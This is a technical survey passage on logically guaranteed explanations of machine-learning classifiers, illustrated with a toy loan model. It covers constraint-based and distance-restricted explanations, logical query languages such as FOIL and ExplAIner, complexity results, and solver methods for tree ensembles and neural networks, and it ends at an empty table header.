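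Coverage can't identify which feature the model uses if two features always occur together. If low debt also always came with high income, {I} and {D} would cover the same people. Cooper and Amgoud's most selective method would then return only one of them, and its definition allows either. The bank could tell the applicant that her income was enough. This would be true of all possible applicants, even though the model doesn't use income.

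### Rules mined from data

Someone has to supply the constraints, and Yu and colleagues do so by extracting them from data. They ignore the class and treat each feature in turn as something to predict from the others. A solver then lists short if-then rules that have no exceptions in the training data, such as "if the person is a husband, the person is married". The team tested this method on 62 versions of 24 public datasets and found an average of 1,964 rules per version when each rule could mention at most five feature values.

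The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for boosted trees.

| Dataset | "Why?", no rules | "Why?", with rules | "Why not?", no rules | "Why not?", with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Loans | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Reoffending (second dataset) | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

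For binarized neural networks on the census data, abductive explanations shrank even more, from 7.51 features to 3.00.

Contrastive explanations grew larger because some single changes produce impossible records. In one example, a model predicts a low income for a separated man who lives outside a family. Changing his marital status to "married" changes the prediction, but the new record describes a married man who lives outside a family. If the rules exclude such records and require husbands to be married, his marital status and family relationship have to change together.

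Yu and colleagues also repeated the strict test of LIME, SHAP and Anchors, in which one exception makes an explanation wrong, but ignored exceptions that broke a mined rule. For LIME and SHAP, they treated the features whose weights favoured the prediction as the explanation.

| Method | Boosted trees: correct, no rules | Boosted trees: correct, with rules | Binarized networks: correct, no rules | Binarized networks: correct, with rules |
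|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38.3% | 60.6% | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | 72.9% | 93.8% | 58.9% | 95.0% |
| Anchors | 13.9% | 73.0% | 6.6% | 70.1% |

Many of the exceptions that count against Anchors are therefore records that the rules exclude. SHAP's high scores are less impressive than they look, because a long list of features is more likely to be sufficient, and most of the correct explanations contained superfluous features. Adding rules can only remove exceptions, so the scores could not fall. The improvement is meaningful only if the excluded records really don't occur.

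The evidence on that is weaker than it appears. On held-out data, the average rule was more than 99 per cent accurate, but a record counts against a rule only if it meets its conditions but breaks its conclusion. A rule whose conditions fit 2 per cent of records could therefore fail for half of those and still be 99 per cent accurate. Small error rates also add up across many rules. If 2,000 rules each fail for 1 per cent of new records, a new record breaks 20 rules on average.

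A single explanation usually depends on only some of the rules. To find them, Yu and colleagues first check whether the explanation holds without any rules. If it doesn't, they try removing each rule in turn and keep those the explanation needs. A reader can then judge these rules directly.

### When the constraint is false

Suppose the bank tells the applicant (1,1,0) that her high income was enough, and then the model declines a high earner with high debt. If the bank had said "high income is enough, provided that it always comes with low debt", its statement would still be true, but it would no longer apply to high earners in general.

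The applicant could also break the rule herself, and a regularity among past applicants is a poor basis for advice about changes that would break it. Over the whole feature space, {D} is a contrastive explanation of her approval, so she would learn that higher debt alone could get her declined. The constraint removes this explanation because no high earner in the bank's data has high debt. If she then takes out a large mortgage before the bank processes a second application, the model will decline it.

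Constraints that follow from the meaning of the features are safer. For example, nobody belongs to two age groups, and the bank's software can reject a form with two selected. If the software enforces a constraint, the excluded inputs never reach the model, and the explanation holds for every application the bank processes.

### Inputs near the instance

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, restrict the statement by distance instead. For an instance v and a distance ε, a set of features X is sufficient if

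> for every x within distance ε of v: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all features i in X, then f(x) = f(v).

A distance-restricted abductive explanation is a minimal set of this kind. A distance-restricted contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to produce a different output while staying within distance ε of the original input. The distance can be the number of features that differ, the sum of the changes or the largest single change. If the distance is the number of features that differ and ε allows all of them to change, both definitions are the same as the ordinary ones.

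The table gives the abductive explanations for three applicants when distance is the number of changed answers.

| Greatest distance | (1,1,1), approved | (1,1,0), approved | (0,0,0), declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty set | {I,D} | {G} |
| 2 or 3 | {G}, {I,D} | {I,D} | {I,G}, {D,G} |

Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with numerical features. A model returns class 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. For the instance (1,1,1), all three values must be fixed to guarantee class 1 over the whole feature space. If the changes to the instance can total at most 1, fixing x₁ = 1 is enough, because x₂ + x₃ can't exceed 3.

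These definitions connect explanation with robustness. An adversarial example must lie within distance ε of the instance, and a model is robust at an instance if it has no such example. A distance-restricted abductive explanation is a minimal set of features such that fixing them rules out every adversarial example. A program that searches for adversarial examples can therefore also find explanations. It follows the standard one-pass procedure and keeps a feature fixed if releasing it would allow an adversarial example. Marques-Silva describes this as an alternative for complex neural networks, for which computing ordinary abductive explanations has remained infeasible.

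Huang and Marques-Silva's definition makes "local" explanation rigorous, as they say, but somebody still has to choose the distance and, as with "the smallest change", a common scale for features such as income and years of employment. The explanation can change with that scale. Some nearby inputs may also be impossible, so Izza and Marques-Silva's definitions allow constraints as well as a distance.

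### When the empty set is enough

If X is empty, no features have to match, and the definition requires only that every input within distance ε get the same output as the instance. This is robustness at that instance. The empty set is therefore sufficient exactly when the model is robust there, and it is then the only abductive explanation, because every other set contains it. For the applicant (1,1,1), this happens at distance 1, because she would still get the loan if any one feature changed.

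No contrastive explanation exists in that case because there is no adversarial example to provide one. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) treats this as a special case of the duality. The empty set trivially hits every set on an empty list, and no set can share a feature with the empty set.

Cooper and Amgoud require that an explainer never return an empty explanation, because they consider it uninformative. An applicant who asks which features mattered would be disappointed to receive a blank list, and the list would be the same for a robust approval as for a robust refusal.

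But the blank list does convey information. It means that no change to a single answer would have altered the decision, which could be false, and is false for the applicant (1,1,0). The problem is presenting this as a list of features. The bank could give her the sentence itself and then increase the distance until some features become necessary. For (1,1,1), this happens at distance 2, where the explanations are {G} and {I,D}.

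Not every instance can have an empty explanation. Izza and Marques-Silva prove this for any model with real-valued features that returns more than one class. The class must change somewhere on a straight line between two inputs of different classes, and there are inputs of another class arbitrarily close to that point. An instance at that point therefore has a non-empty explanation, however small the distance. They also searched 13 binarized neural networks for pairs of images that differed in one input value but received different classes. They found a pair for every network, taking at most 158 seconds per network. The search covered all combinations of pixel values, so the images didn't have to be realistic.

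### Completing the statement

If an explanation covers the whole feature space, the bank needs to say that the explanation applies to every combination of answers the form allows. If the explanation relies on a constraint, the bank also has to state the rules, where they came from and whether the software enforces them. For example, "High income was enough" becomes "the model approves every applicant with a high income, assuming that none of them has high debt; this was true of all our past applicants, but we don't check it".

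A distance-restricted explanation must include the instance, the distance and how the distance is measured. For the declined applicant (0,0,0), the complete statement at distance 1 is "without a guarantor, changing one other answer would not have got you the loan". If the bank shortened this to "the lack of a guarantor was enough for refusal", the applicant could conclude that raising his income and paying off his debts would be pointless, even though doing both would get him the loan.

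## Is there one logical language for questions about a model?

Each kind of explanation so far has had its own definition, and researchers have usually written a new program to compute each one. With a database, by contrast, a clerk who wants a list of overdue loans writes the request in a standard query language, and the software works out how to answer it. Some logicians want to question models in the same way. The user would write a question as a formula, and a general program would evaluate it on the model.

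### Definitions as formulas

Arenas, Baez and colleagues introduced such a language, FOIL (first-order interpretability logic), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021). Its objects are partial instances, which are records whose answers may be left blank. If ? marks a blank, (1,1,?) describes an applicant with a high income and low debt, and leaves open whether the applicant has a guarantor. Its completions are (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The loan model has 27 partial instances, because each of the three answers can be 1, 0 or blank.

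FOIL has two basic predicates. "x ⊆ y" means that y has the same answer as x wherever x is filled in, and "Pos(x)" means that x has no blanks and the model approves it. The other notions are defined using these two.

| Predicate | Definition |
|---|---|
| Full(x) | for every y, if x ⊆ y then y ⊆ x |
| AllPos(x) | for every y, if x ⊆ y and Full(y), then Pos(y) |
| Sufficient(x,y) | Full(x) and y ⊆ x; also AllPos(y) if Pos(x), and AllNeg(y) if not |
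| Minimal(x,y) | Sufficient(x,y), and for every z, if z ⊂ y then not Sufficient(x,z) |
| Relevant(x,i) | there is a y such that Minimal(x,y) and i ⊆ y |

Full(x) means that x has no blanks. AllPos(x) means that the model approves every completion of x, and AllNeg(x) means that it refuses every one. "z ⊂ y" means that z fills in some but not all of y's answers, and i is a partial instance with a single answer filled in.

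The formula Minimal is true for the applicant (1,1,1) and the partial instance (1,1,?). The model approves both completions of (1,1,?), so (1,1,?) is sufficient. The smaller partial instances (1,?,?), (?,1,?) and (?,?,?) are not sufficient, because the model declines their completions (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0), respectively. The same formula works for any yes/no model with any number of yes/no features.

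FOIL can also express questions that aren't about explanations. Arenas and colleagues give the example of a bank that asks whether its model would accept anyone who is married and has no children. Another formula tests whether a decision is biased, in the narrow sense that changing only protected features could reverse it. If the law barred the bank from considering guarantors, the approval of (0,1,1) would be biased because the model declines (0,1,0), but the approval of (1,1,1) would not be, because the model also approves (1,1,0).

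### What FOIL can't express or evaluate cheaply

The applicant (1,1,1) has two abductive explanations, and {G} is the smallest. FOIL can express that an explanation is minimal, but *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023) proves that no FOIL formula can express that it is the smallest.

A later version of the proof uses models that, like the loan model, approve an applicant if all the features in one group are 1 or all those in another group are. An applicant whose features are all 1 has one abductive explanation for each group, and the smaller group gives the smaller explanation. Each formula has a fixed number of nested quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"), so if the groups are large enough, it can't distinguish groups of equal size from groups that differ in size by one feature.

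FOIL's other weakness is that its formulas can be computationally hard to evaluate. Suppose we ask whether a partial record has a completion that the model approves and would still approve after any single change. For the loan model and a blank record, the answer is yes, because (1,1,1) is such a completion. In general, this question is NP-hard even for decision trees. The question places a "for every" inside a "there is", and further alternations can make a question harder still. The polynomial hierarchy ranks such problems in levels of difficulty, and for every level there is a FOIL formula that is at least that hard to evaluate on decision trees.

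The natural tool for answering these questions is a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. SAT solvers often answer a single "there is" question quickly, even when it is NP-hard. But if the levels of the hierarchy are distinct, as most theorists believe, no manageable number of solver calls can answer every FOIL question.

Simpler questions can be answered quickly. The 2021 prototype, which handled only queries that don't mix the two quantifiers, answered 60 random queries on 24 decision trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 features. The average time was 0.2 seconds, and no query took more than 2.5 seconds.

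### ExplAIner

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, extend FOIL in one respect and restrict it in another. Their language, ExplAIner, adds a predicate that compares how many answers two partial instances fill in. It then builds formulas in three layers:

1. The first layer contains formulas about partial instances alone, which use ⊆ and the size comparison and don't mention the model.
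2. The second layer adds AllPos, AllNeg and "there is". "For every" may range only over partial instances with one answer filled in, and there are just two of these per feature.
3. The third layer combines formulas from the second with "not", "and" and "or".

ExplAIner can form an unrestricted "for every" by putting "not" in front of "there is", so it can still express that no smaller sufficient set exists. With the size comparison, it can also express that an explanation is the smallest. But it doesn't allow an unrestricted "for every" inside a "there is".

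Relevance therefore needs a new formula, because the one in FOIL requires a y such that every smaller z is insufficient. The ExplAIner formula instead requires a sufficient w that contains the feature and becomes insufficient without it. For income and the applicant (1,1,1), w can be (1,1,?), because removing income leaves (?,1,?), which isn't sufficient. The two formulas are equivalent, by the same argument that linked corrected SHAP scores to relevance.

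Because of these restrictions, any given ExplAIner query needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, however large the model, although each call may take longer on a larger one. This holds for models on which a program can test AllPos and AllNeg quickly, including decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit. In a decision tree, the program follows every branch compatible with the filled-in answers and checks where it ends. Nobody knows a fast test for neural networks in general, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

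Checking a proposed explanation can be easier than finding one. For some ExplAIner formulas, finding an answer probably takes more than a manageable number of solver calls. Arenas and colleagues therefore define a fragment called Opt-FOIL, in which the user states a condition and an order, and the program looks for an answer that meets the condition and has nothing below it in the order. If the condition is sufficiency for (1,1,1) and the order prefers fewer filled-in answers, the search can go like this:

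1. The solver finds a first sufficient partial instance, (1,1,1) itself.
2. Asked for one with fewer answers, it finds (1,1,?).
3. Asked again, it finds (?,?,1).
4. Only (?,?,?) has fewer answers, and it isn't sufficient, so the search stops with the guarantor.

If the order were ⊂ instead, the search would stop at (1,1,?), which is minimal but not the smallest. Users can also combine conditions. For example, a query for an explanation that covers both (1,1,1) and (0,0,1) returns (?,?,1).

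The evidence on speed comes from the 2023 version of the language, which covered only decision trees. Its program answered queries in seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. However, Arenas and colleagues implemented only part of the language. Their general method for first-layer formulas is fast in theory, but its constant factors are too large for practical use, so they translated the common predicates for the solver by hand. A user who needs a new predicate may therefore still need new code.

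They also tried it on 500-leaf trees, each of which recognises one handwritten digit. Adding one white pixel to an image of a 3 changed its class. For an image of an 8, the largest change that preserved the class was to flip every pixel. This shows only that the image and its negative get the same class, though they conclude from it that the model is "somewhat invariant" to swapping black and white.

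### Inputs as possible worlds

Liu and Lorini applied Lewis's semantics for counterfactuals to classifiers. They use modal logic, which deals with what holds in other possible situations, and treat each input as a possible world. Their language has an operator for each set of features instead of partial instances. For example, "[I,D] approved" is true at an input if the model approves every input that matches it on income and debt.

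At (1,1,1), "[I,D] approved" is true, and "[I] approved" and "[D] approved" are false. These three facts make {I,D} an abductive explanation. The sensitivity reading of "income: +0.3" becomes "not [D,G] approved", which means the model declines some input with the same debt and guarantor entries. This formula is false at (1,1,1) and true at (1,1,0).

These formulas are short because they name the features. But the basic language can't express "there is a set of features", so a formula for relevance has to list the possible sets, and the list can double with every added feature. In FOIL, one formula for relevance works for models of all sizes. For the loan model, though, a modal formula can state that {G} is the smallest explanation, because there are only a few sets to compare. FOIL's inability to define "smallest" means that no single formula defines it for every model.

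Liu and Lorini also extend the approach to black boxes, where an observer doesn't know which classifier is in use. A possible situation then consists of an input and a classifier. One operator varies only the input, and another varies only the classifier.

Suppose an observer has narrowed the bank's model down to two candidates, "(I and D) or G" and "I or G", which differ only on (1,0,0). For the approved applicant (1,1,0), income and low debt are sufficient under both candidates, so the observer knows they were enough. But the observer doesn't know whether low debt was needed, because income alone is sufficient under the second candidate. If the observer then learns that the bank declined (1,0,0), only the first candidate remains, and the observer knows that {I,D} is an abductive explanation. The other languages can express that {I,D} was an abductive explanation all along, but they can't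 express that someone doesn't yet know it.

### Reasons by quantification

Another approach derives a single formula that contains all the sufficient sets, instead of searching for them one at a time. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, called this formula the complete reason. It uses only the instance's values, joined by "and" and "or", and is the most general formula of this kind that entails the class. Without the restriction to the instance's values, the most general formula would be the formula for the class itself, like the broadest space explanation.

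*On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) shows how to calculate the complete reason with an operator that handles one answer at a time. For a yes/no feature, let a be the applicant's answer and Δ the formula for the class. The operator replaces Δ with

> (Δ with the applicant's answer) and (a or Δ with the opposite answer)

For the approved applicant (1,1,0), we can apply the operator first to the answer "no guarantor". The loan formula becomes "I and D" if there is no guarantor and is always true if there is one. The operator therefore gives "(I and D) and (no guarantor or true)", which simplifies to "I and D". Applying it to income and debt changes nothing. The calculation has removed the route to approval that depends on a guarantor, which this applicant doesn't have.

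For (1,1,1), both routes use her own answers, so the complete reason is the whole formula, which we can write in two ways:

- (I and D) or G
- (I or G) and (D or G)

The parts of the first version, {I,D} and {G}, are her abductive explanations, and the parts of the second, {I,G} and {D,G}, are her contrastive explanations. In general, the abductive explanations are the prime implicants of the complete reason, and the contrastive explanations are its prime implicates, the strongest "or" statements it entails. The duality between "Why?" and "Why not?" therefore corresponds to the two standard forms of one formula.

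When features can have more than two values, the complete reason can be uninformative. *Logic for Explainable AI* gives the example of a decision tree that divides age and body mass index into ranges. For a person aged 42 with an index of 28, the complete reason only repeats the ranges that contain those values, "at least 40, and from 27 to 30". A second operator produces the general reason, which may use any range that includes the person's values. In this example, the general reason is "at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25".

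General reasons also improve on contrastive explanations, which list the features to change but not their new values. In another example, a model's decision is yes for Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. One contrastive explanation consists of weight and blood type, but only three of the six ways to change both lead to a different decision. The explanations derived from the general reason identify exactly those three.

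The operators are fast if the formula for the class has a suitable form. For instance, if it consists of "or" statements joined by "and", they take time proportional to its length. Some checks for bias need only the complete reason, so a program can skip listing the abductive explanations, which can be very numerous. Translating the model into a suitable formula often takes the most computation. Researchers have done this for Bayesian networks, decision trees and some neural networks. In one small network that distinguishes 0 from 1 in images of 256 pixels, three white pixels were enough to guarantee "0", whatever the other pixels were.

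### When a new rule contradicts the old ones

A bank that stores explanations of its model's decisions may later receive a rule that conflicts with them. In *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, Rago and Martinez (2024) address this problem with belief change theory, which studies how to revise a set of beliefs in response to new information. Their knowledge base contains the model's known decisions and the rules that explain them, and the new information is a rule that a user gives as feedback.

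Suppose the knowledge base contains the approval of (1,0,1) and the rule "guarantor, therefore approved". A loan officer adds "high debt, therefore declined", which contradicts both. Rago and Martinez describe three ways to proceed:

- While developers are still building the model, the feedback takes priority. The bank records (1,0,1) as a refusal and limits the old rule to applicants with low debt.
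- While several experts are evaluating the model, neither side has automatic priority, and the bank may weaken the old rules, the new one or both.
- Once the model is in use, existing knowledge takes priority. The bank could accept only the part of the new rule that fits, "high debt and no guarantor, therefore declined".

They then examine which established principles of belief change suit each case. The principle of always accepting new information suits only development, while the principle of giving up an old rule only if it contributes to a conflict suits all three cases. They warn that accepting part of a rule can introduce bias, for example if the remaining part applies only to an ethnic minority. They leave the revision procedures to future work.

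These revisions change the knowledge base but not the model. If the bank records (1,0,1) as a refusal, its explanations describe the model the loan officer wants, while the real model still approves such applicants. Rago and Martinez suggest measuring this gap to decide when to retrain the model. Until it retrains the model, the bank shouldn't give applicants the revised rules as explanations.

A conflict between two explanations of the same fixed model is simpler to resolve, because running the model on an input that both explanations cover identifies at least one false explanation.

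### What none of them says about weights

The table compares the four languages for stating explanations. Belief change isn't among them, because it revises rules rather than evaluating questions.

| Language | What it can say | What evaluation costs |
|---|---|---|
| FOIL | sufficient, minimal and relevant, but not smallest | for some questions, too much for any manageable number of SAT calls, even on decision trees |
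| ExplAIner | all of these, and smallest | a fixed number of SAT calls per query, if AllPos and AllNeg are fast to test |
| Modal logic | the same notions for a given list of features, and what an observer knows | little if the whole table of inputs is available, but the table doubles with each yes/no feature |
| Complete reasons | all abductive and contrastive explanations of an instance in one formula | little for a formula in a suitable form, but obtaining one can be expensive |

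None of these languages, in the form described here, has a general formula for a score such as "income: 1/12". Arenas and colleagues explain that SHAP scores depend on how many completions of a partial instance the model approves, and that computing them requires adding up these counts over all sets of features. FOIL can express that the model approves all completions, or at least one, but it can't count them. ExplAIner counts filled-in answers, not approvals. Without a way to count approvals, these languages also can't express rules with exceptions, such as "the model approves 95 per cent of applicants with a high income".

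A corrected SHAP score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, so FOIL and ExplAIner can express whether the score is zero, but not how large it is.

Arenas and colleagues suggest adding an operator that counts approved completions. For (1,?,?), it would return 3 out of 4, the value SHAP gives to income alone. A further operator that sums over sets of features would make "income: 1/12" a formula that is true or false of the model, though it would still be a statement about averages.

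## Can logically guaranteed explanations be computed for real models?

With a query language, the program that evaluates the query does the difficult computation. In the loan model, that program can check two rows to confirm that a high income and low debt were enough for approval. In a model with a hundred yes/no features, an explanation that fixes ten of them leaves more than 10²⁷ possible inputs. That is too many to run the model on each one, so the program has to reason about the model instead.

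### Dropping features one at a time

The standard method translates the model into constraints and uses a solver to look for a counterexample. For the applicant (1,1,1), it has five steps:

1. Write the model as a constraint on its output o, which is 1 if and only if "(I and D) or G" is true.
2. Require a different output from the one she received, so o = 0.
3. Add her answers, I = 1, D = 1 and G = 1. The constraints now contradict each other, because the model approves her.
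4. Take away one answer and run the solver. If the constraints still contradict each other, leave that answer out for good. If the solver finds a solution, it has found an input with a different output, so put the answer back.
5. Repeat step 4 for each of the other answers.

The remaining answers form an abductive explanation. The order of the tests determines which one.

| Order | First test | Second test | Third test | Result |
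|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, G | drop I | drop D | keep G, because the model declines (0,0,0) | {G} |
| G, I, D | drop G | keep I, because the model declines (0,1,0) | keep D, because the model declines (1,0,0) | {I,D} |

Four of the six orders return {G}. The other two, which test the guarantor first, return {I,D}. Both explanations are correct, but whoever sets the order decides which one the applicant sees. A bank could keep an awkward feature out of its explanations by always testing it first, unless the feature is in every abductive explanation.

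In his 2026 overview, Marques-Silva points out that the remaining answers form what solver researchers call a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of constraints that still produces the contradiction but would not if any one were removed. Programs that explain models can therefore reuse existing algorithms for finding such subsets.

The method needs only one solver call per feature, but it may miss the smallest explanation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes how programs use hitting sets to find it. For (1,1,1), the search might start with the empty set. The solver finds a refusal, which yields the contrastive explanation {I,G}. The program then tries a smallest set that contains at least one of these features, such as {I}. This set is not sufficient because the model refuses (1,0,0), which yields {D,G}. The smallest set that hits both contrastive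 explanations is {G}, and it is sufficient, so no smaller explanation exists. Each failure rules out some candidates, but a large model may require a huge number of rounds.

### Which questions are hard for which models

For some models, a program can test sufficiency without a solver. The bank could write the loan model as a scorecard, a linear model with a cut-off, that gives 1 point for a high income, 1 for low debt and 2 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 2 points. To test a set of the applicant's features, we assume she loses the points for the others. {I,D} is sufficient because it keeps 2 points, but {I} keeps only 1 and is not. Taking the features with the most points first gives the smallest explanation, {G}.

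The same worst-case test works for any monotonic model, in which a better answer never hurts the applicant. We set all the free features to their worst values and run the model once, without needing access to its inner workings. Testing sufficiency on a decision tree doesn't need a solver either.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares how hard five questions about a single instance are to answer for models with yes/no features.

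| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing this feature alone alter the output? | P | P | P |
| Is this set sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this feature irrelevant? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| What share of matching inputs gets the same output? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

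The entries name complexity classes:

- **P:** the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.
- **NP:** a program can quickly check a proof of any "yes" answer.
- **coNP:** a program can quickly check a proof of any "no" answer. To show that a set isn't sufficient, for instance, one counterexample is enough.
- **Σ₂ᵖ:** the question has the form "is there a set such that, for every input, ...", so even checking a proposed set can be hard.
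- **Π₂ᵖ:** the same with "for every" first and "there is" second.
- **#P:** the task is to count the cases that pass a quick test.

A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. No known algorithm solves any of the complete problems in the table quickly in all cases.

The first row, the sensitivity reading of "income: +0.3", is the easiest to check because the bank only has to change one answer and run the model again. Finding out whether income is relevant is much harder because it may involve many sufficient sets. The last row is the quantity used in probabilistic explanations. It is hard to compute even for linear models, and a search for the shortest probabilistic explanation has to compare it across many sets.

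### One applicant or all of them

Bassan, Amir and Katz also study these questions for all instances at once. A set of features is globally sufficient if their values always determine the output. In the loan model, only {I,D,G} is globally sufficient, because each feature decides the outcome for some applicant.

They prove that every model has exactly one minimal set of this kind. It contains every feature that can change the output on its own for at least one input, so the deletion method finds it regardless of the order in which it tests the features. A single instance, by contrast, can have many minimal sets. If a model approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 abductive explanations, all of the same size.

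This makes the smallest global set easier to find than the smallest local one for decision trees, where the problem drops from NP-complete to P, and for neural networks, where it drops from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete. For linear models, the global set is harder to find, and the problem rises from P to coNP-complete. For example, in a scorecard with whole-number points, a feature worth 1 point affects someone's decision only if some combination of the other features scores exactly 1 point below the cut-off. Searching for a combination with an exact total is a classic hard problem.

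However, answering the global question doesn't answer the local one. {I,D,G} only lists the features that the model uses, and doesn't explain why the model approved the applicant.

### Forests and boosted trees

These results describe the worst case. In his 2022 overview, Marques-Silva calls it a misconception that computationally hard problems can't be solved at scale, and points out that SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, best support his view.

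A random forest usually takes a majority vote among its trees. Each tree is easy to analyse alone, but the trees share features, so their votes depend on each other. Suppose a bank uses three trees. The first approves applicants with low debt, the second approves those with high debt, and the third approves those with a guarantor. Having a guarantor is enough for approval, because one of the first two trees always approves too. A program that examined the trees separately would find only one guaranteed vote.

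A program can try every combination of one branch from each tree when there are few trees. Three trees with 100 branches each have at most a million combinations, but fifty such trees have up to 10¹⁰⁰. *What makes an Ensemble (Un)interpretable* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues) studies how the difficulty of computing explanations depends on the number, size and type of models in an ensemble.

*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2022) avoids the problem by using majoritary reasons, which are minimal sets of features that guarantee the individual votes of more than half the trees. In the example with three trees, an applicant with low debt and a guarantor has only one majoritary reason, which contains both features, although the guarantor alone is sufficient for the forest's decision. Majoritary reasons can therefore include redundant features, but a simple program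 can find one in time proportional to the size of the problem. In the experiments, the abductive explanations found were slightly larger than the majoritary reasons. They can't always have been the smallest possible, because every majoritary reason contains an abductive explanation.

In boosted trees, the solver has to compare total scores instead of votes. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six small trees that classify irises, two for each of three species. One flower has a petal length of 1.4 and scores 0.72 for setosa. If only the petal length is fixed, setosa still scores 0.72, while versicolor can score at most 0.64 and virginica stays at −0.42, so the petal length is sufficient to guarantee the prediction.

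They find these maximum scores with a MaxSAT solver, which looks for the solution with the greatest total weight. They use one encoding for both boosted trees and random forests, and report that it often outperforms earlier methods based on solvers for general arithmetic.

The method is slow on large ensembles. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (*Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, 2026) found that explaining the classification of one MNIST digit this way took more than 3,000 seconds on average. They propose replacing the trees with a rule ensemble, a list of if-then rules that each add to or subtract from the score for a class. The developer sets the number of rules in advance, whereas the number of branches in a tree can grow exponentially with its depth.

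They also simplify the solver's task. To test a set of features, the solver only has to check whether a rival class can match the predicted class's score, rather than find the rival's greatest possible lead. With around 20,000 rules, explaining one digit took about 1,000 seconds for the more accurate models and 25 seconds for the less accurate ones. A bank that wanted these faster explanations would have to use the rule ensemble for its decisions, because the explanations aren't guaranteed to be true of its old model.

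### Neural networks over the whole feature space

Most of the neural networks in these experiments use the ReLU function, which passes on a neuron's value if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. An exact encoding needs a yes/no variable for each neuron to record which case applies. A network with 48 such neurons has up to 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion. The solver rules out many of them at once, but each added neuron doubles the maximum number of combinations.

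Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, try to avoid the solver by calculating a range for each neuron. In their example, a network has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. Its two outputs are

> a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
>
> b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The network predicts the class with the larger output. For x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, a is 1.4 and b is 0.4, so it predicts the first class. If x₂ is free to vary, the first ReLU term lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and the second between 0.2 and 0.5. Then a is at least 1.1 and b is at most 1.0, so the prediction stays the same and the explanation can omit x₂.

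If x₁ is free instead, the ranges for a and b overlap. This doesn't prove that x₁ is necessary, because the calculation treats the two ReLU terms as if they could vary independently. The program has to run the solver, which would find that the outputs tie when x₁ is 0. The ranges still help because they show that some neurons can never be positive or can never be negative, so the solver needs fewer yes/no variables.

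The table shows the average time per explanation, calculated from the totals that Gomes and colleagues report. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva published the older method in 2019. Both methods return the same explanations.

| Dataset | Features | Layers × neurons per layer | 2019 method, seconds | With ranges, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 6 × 6 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Sonar | 60 | 8 × 12 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
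| Digits | 64 | 6 × 12 | 19.5 | 2.1 |
| MNIST | 784 | 4 × 8 | 73 | 122 |
| MNIST | 784 | 6 × 8 | 459 | 126 |

The new method was slower on the simplest networks and up to nine times as fast on the others. For the larger MNIST network, it cut the solver's total time for 20 images from 9,152 seconds to 0.13. Gomes and colleagues describe the added work as "minimal overhead", but the whole computation still took 2,513 seconds, nearly all of it outside the solver, so a faster solver would save almost no time. They don't report how many features the explanations contained.

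The times in the table show an improvement in speed, but none of these networks had more than about a hundred neurons. Their small size fits Marques-Silva's assessment that exact explanations of neural networks have seen "no observable improvements" since the first experiments in 2019. He reports that researchers have instead turned to distance-restricted and sample-based explanations.

### Images within a small distance

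Restricting the distance makes the ranges much narrower and lets researchers use programs built to verify a network's robustness. *VeriX* (2022) explained image classifiers this way and showed that the order in which it tested pixels strongly affected the size of the explanation and the time needed to compute it. A good order would test unimportant pixels first, but identifying those pixels is the purpose of the explanation.

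*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX's successor, VeriX+, which tests pixels in groups. If the whole group can vary without changing the class, VeriX+ drops it after one solver call. Otherwise, it splits the group in half and tries again. This gives the same result as testing one pixel at a time, but usually takes fewer calls.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once, without a fixed order. It can't test each pixel separately and free all those that pass, because freeing them together might still change the decision. For the applicant (1,1,1), for example, freeing either income or the guarantor alone can't change the decision, but freeing both can.

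FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on how far each rival class's score could exceed the predicted class's score. The limit starts below zero, and each freed pixel raises it by at most a known amount. If every rival's limit stays at or below zero after adding the amounts for a group of pixels, FAME can safely free the whole group. It then recalculates the limits, which may now be tighter, and looks for more pixels to free.

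The result is always sufficient within the chosen distance, but it may contain unnecessary pixels because the limits overestimate how high the rival classes can score. VeriX+ can then remove the unnecessary pixels with an exact solver. The table gives averages for fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign images.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
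|---|---|---|---|
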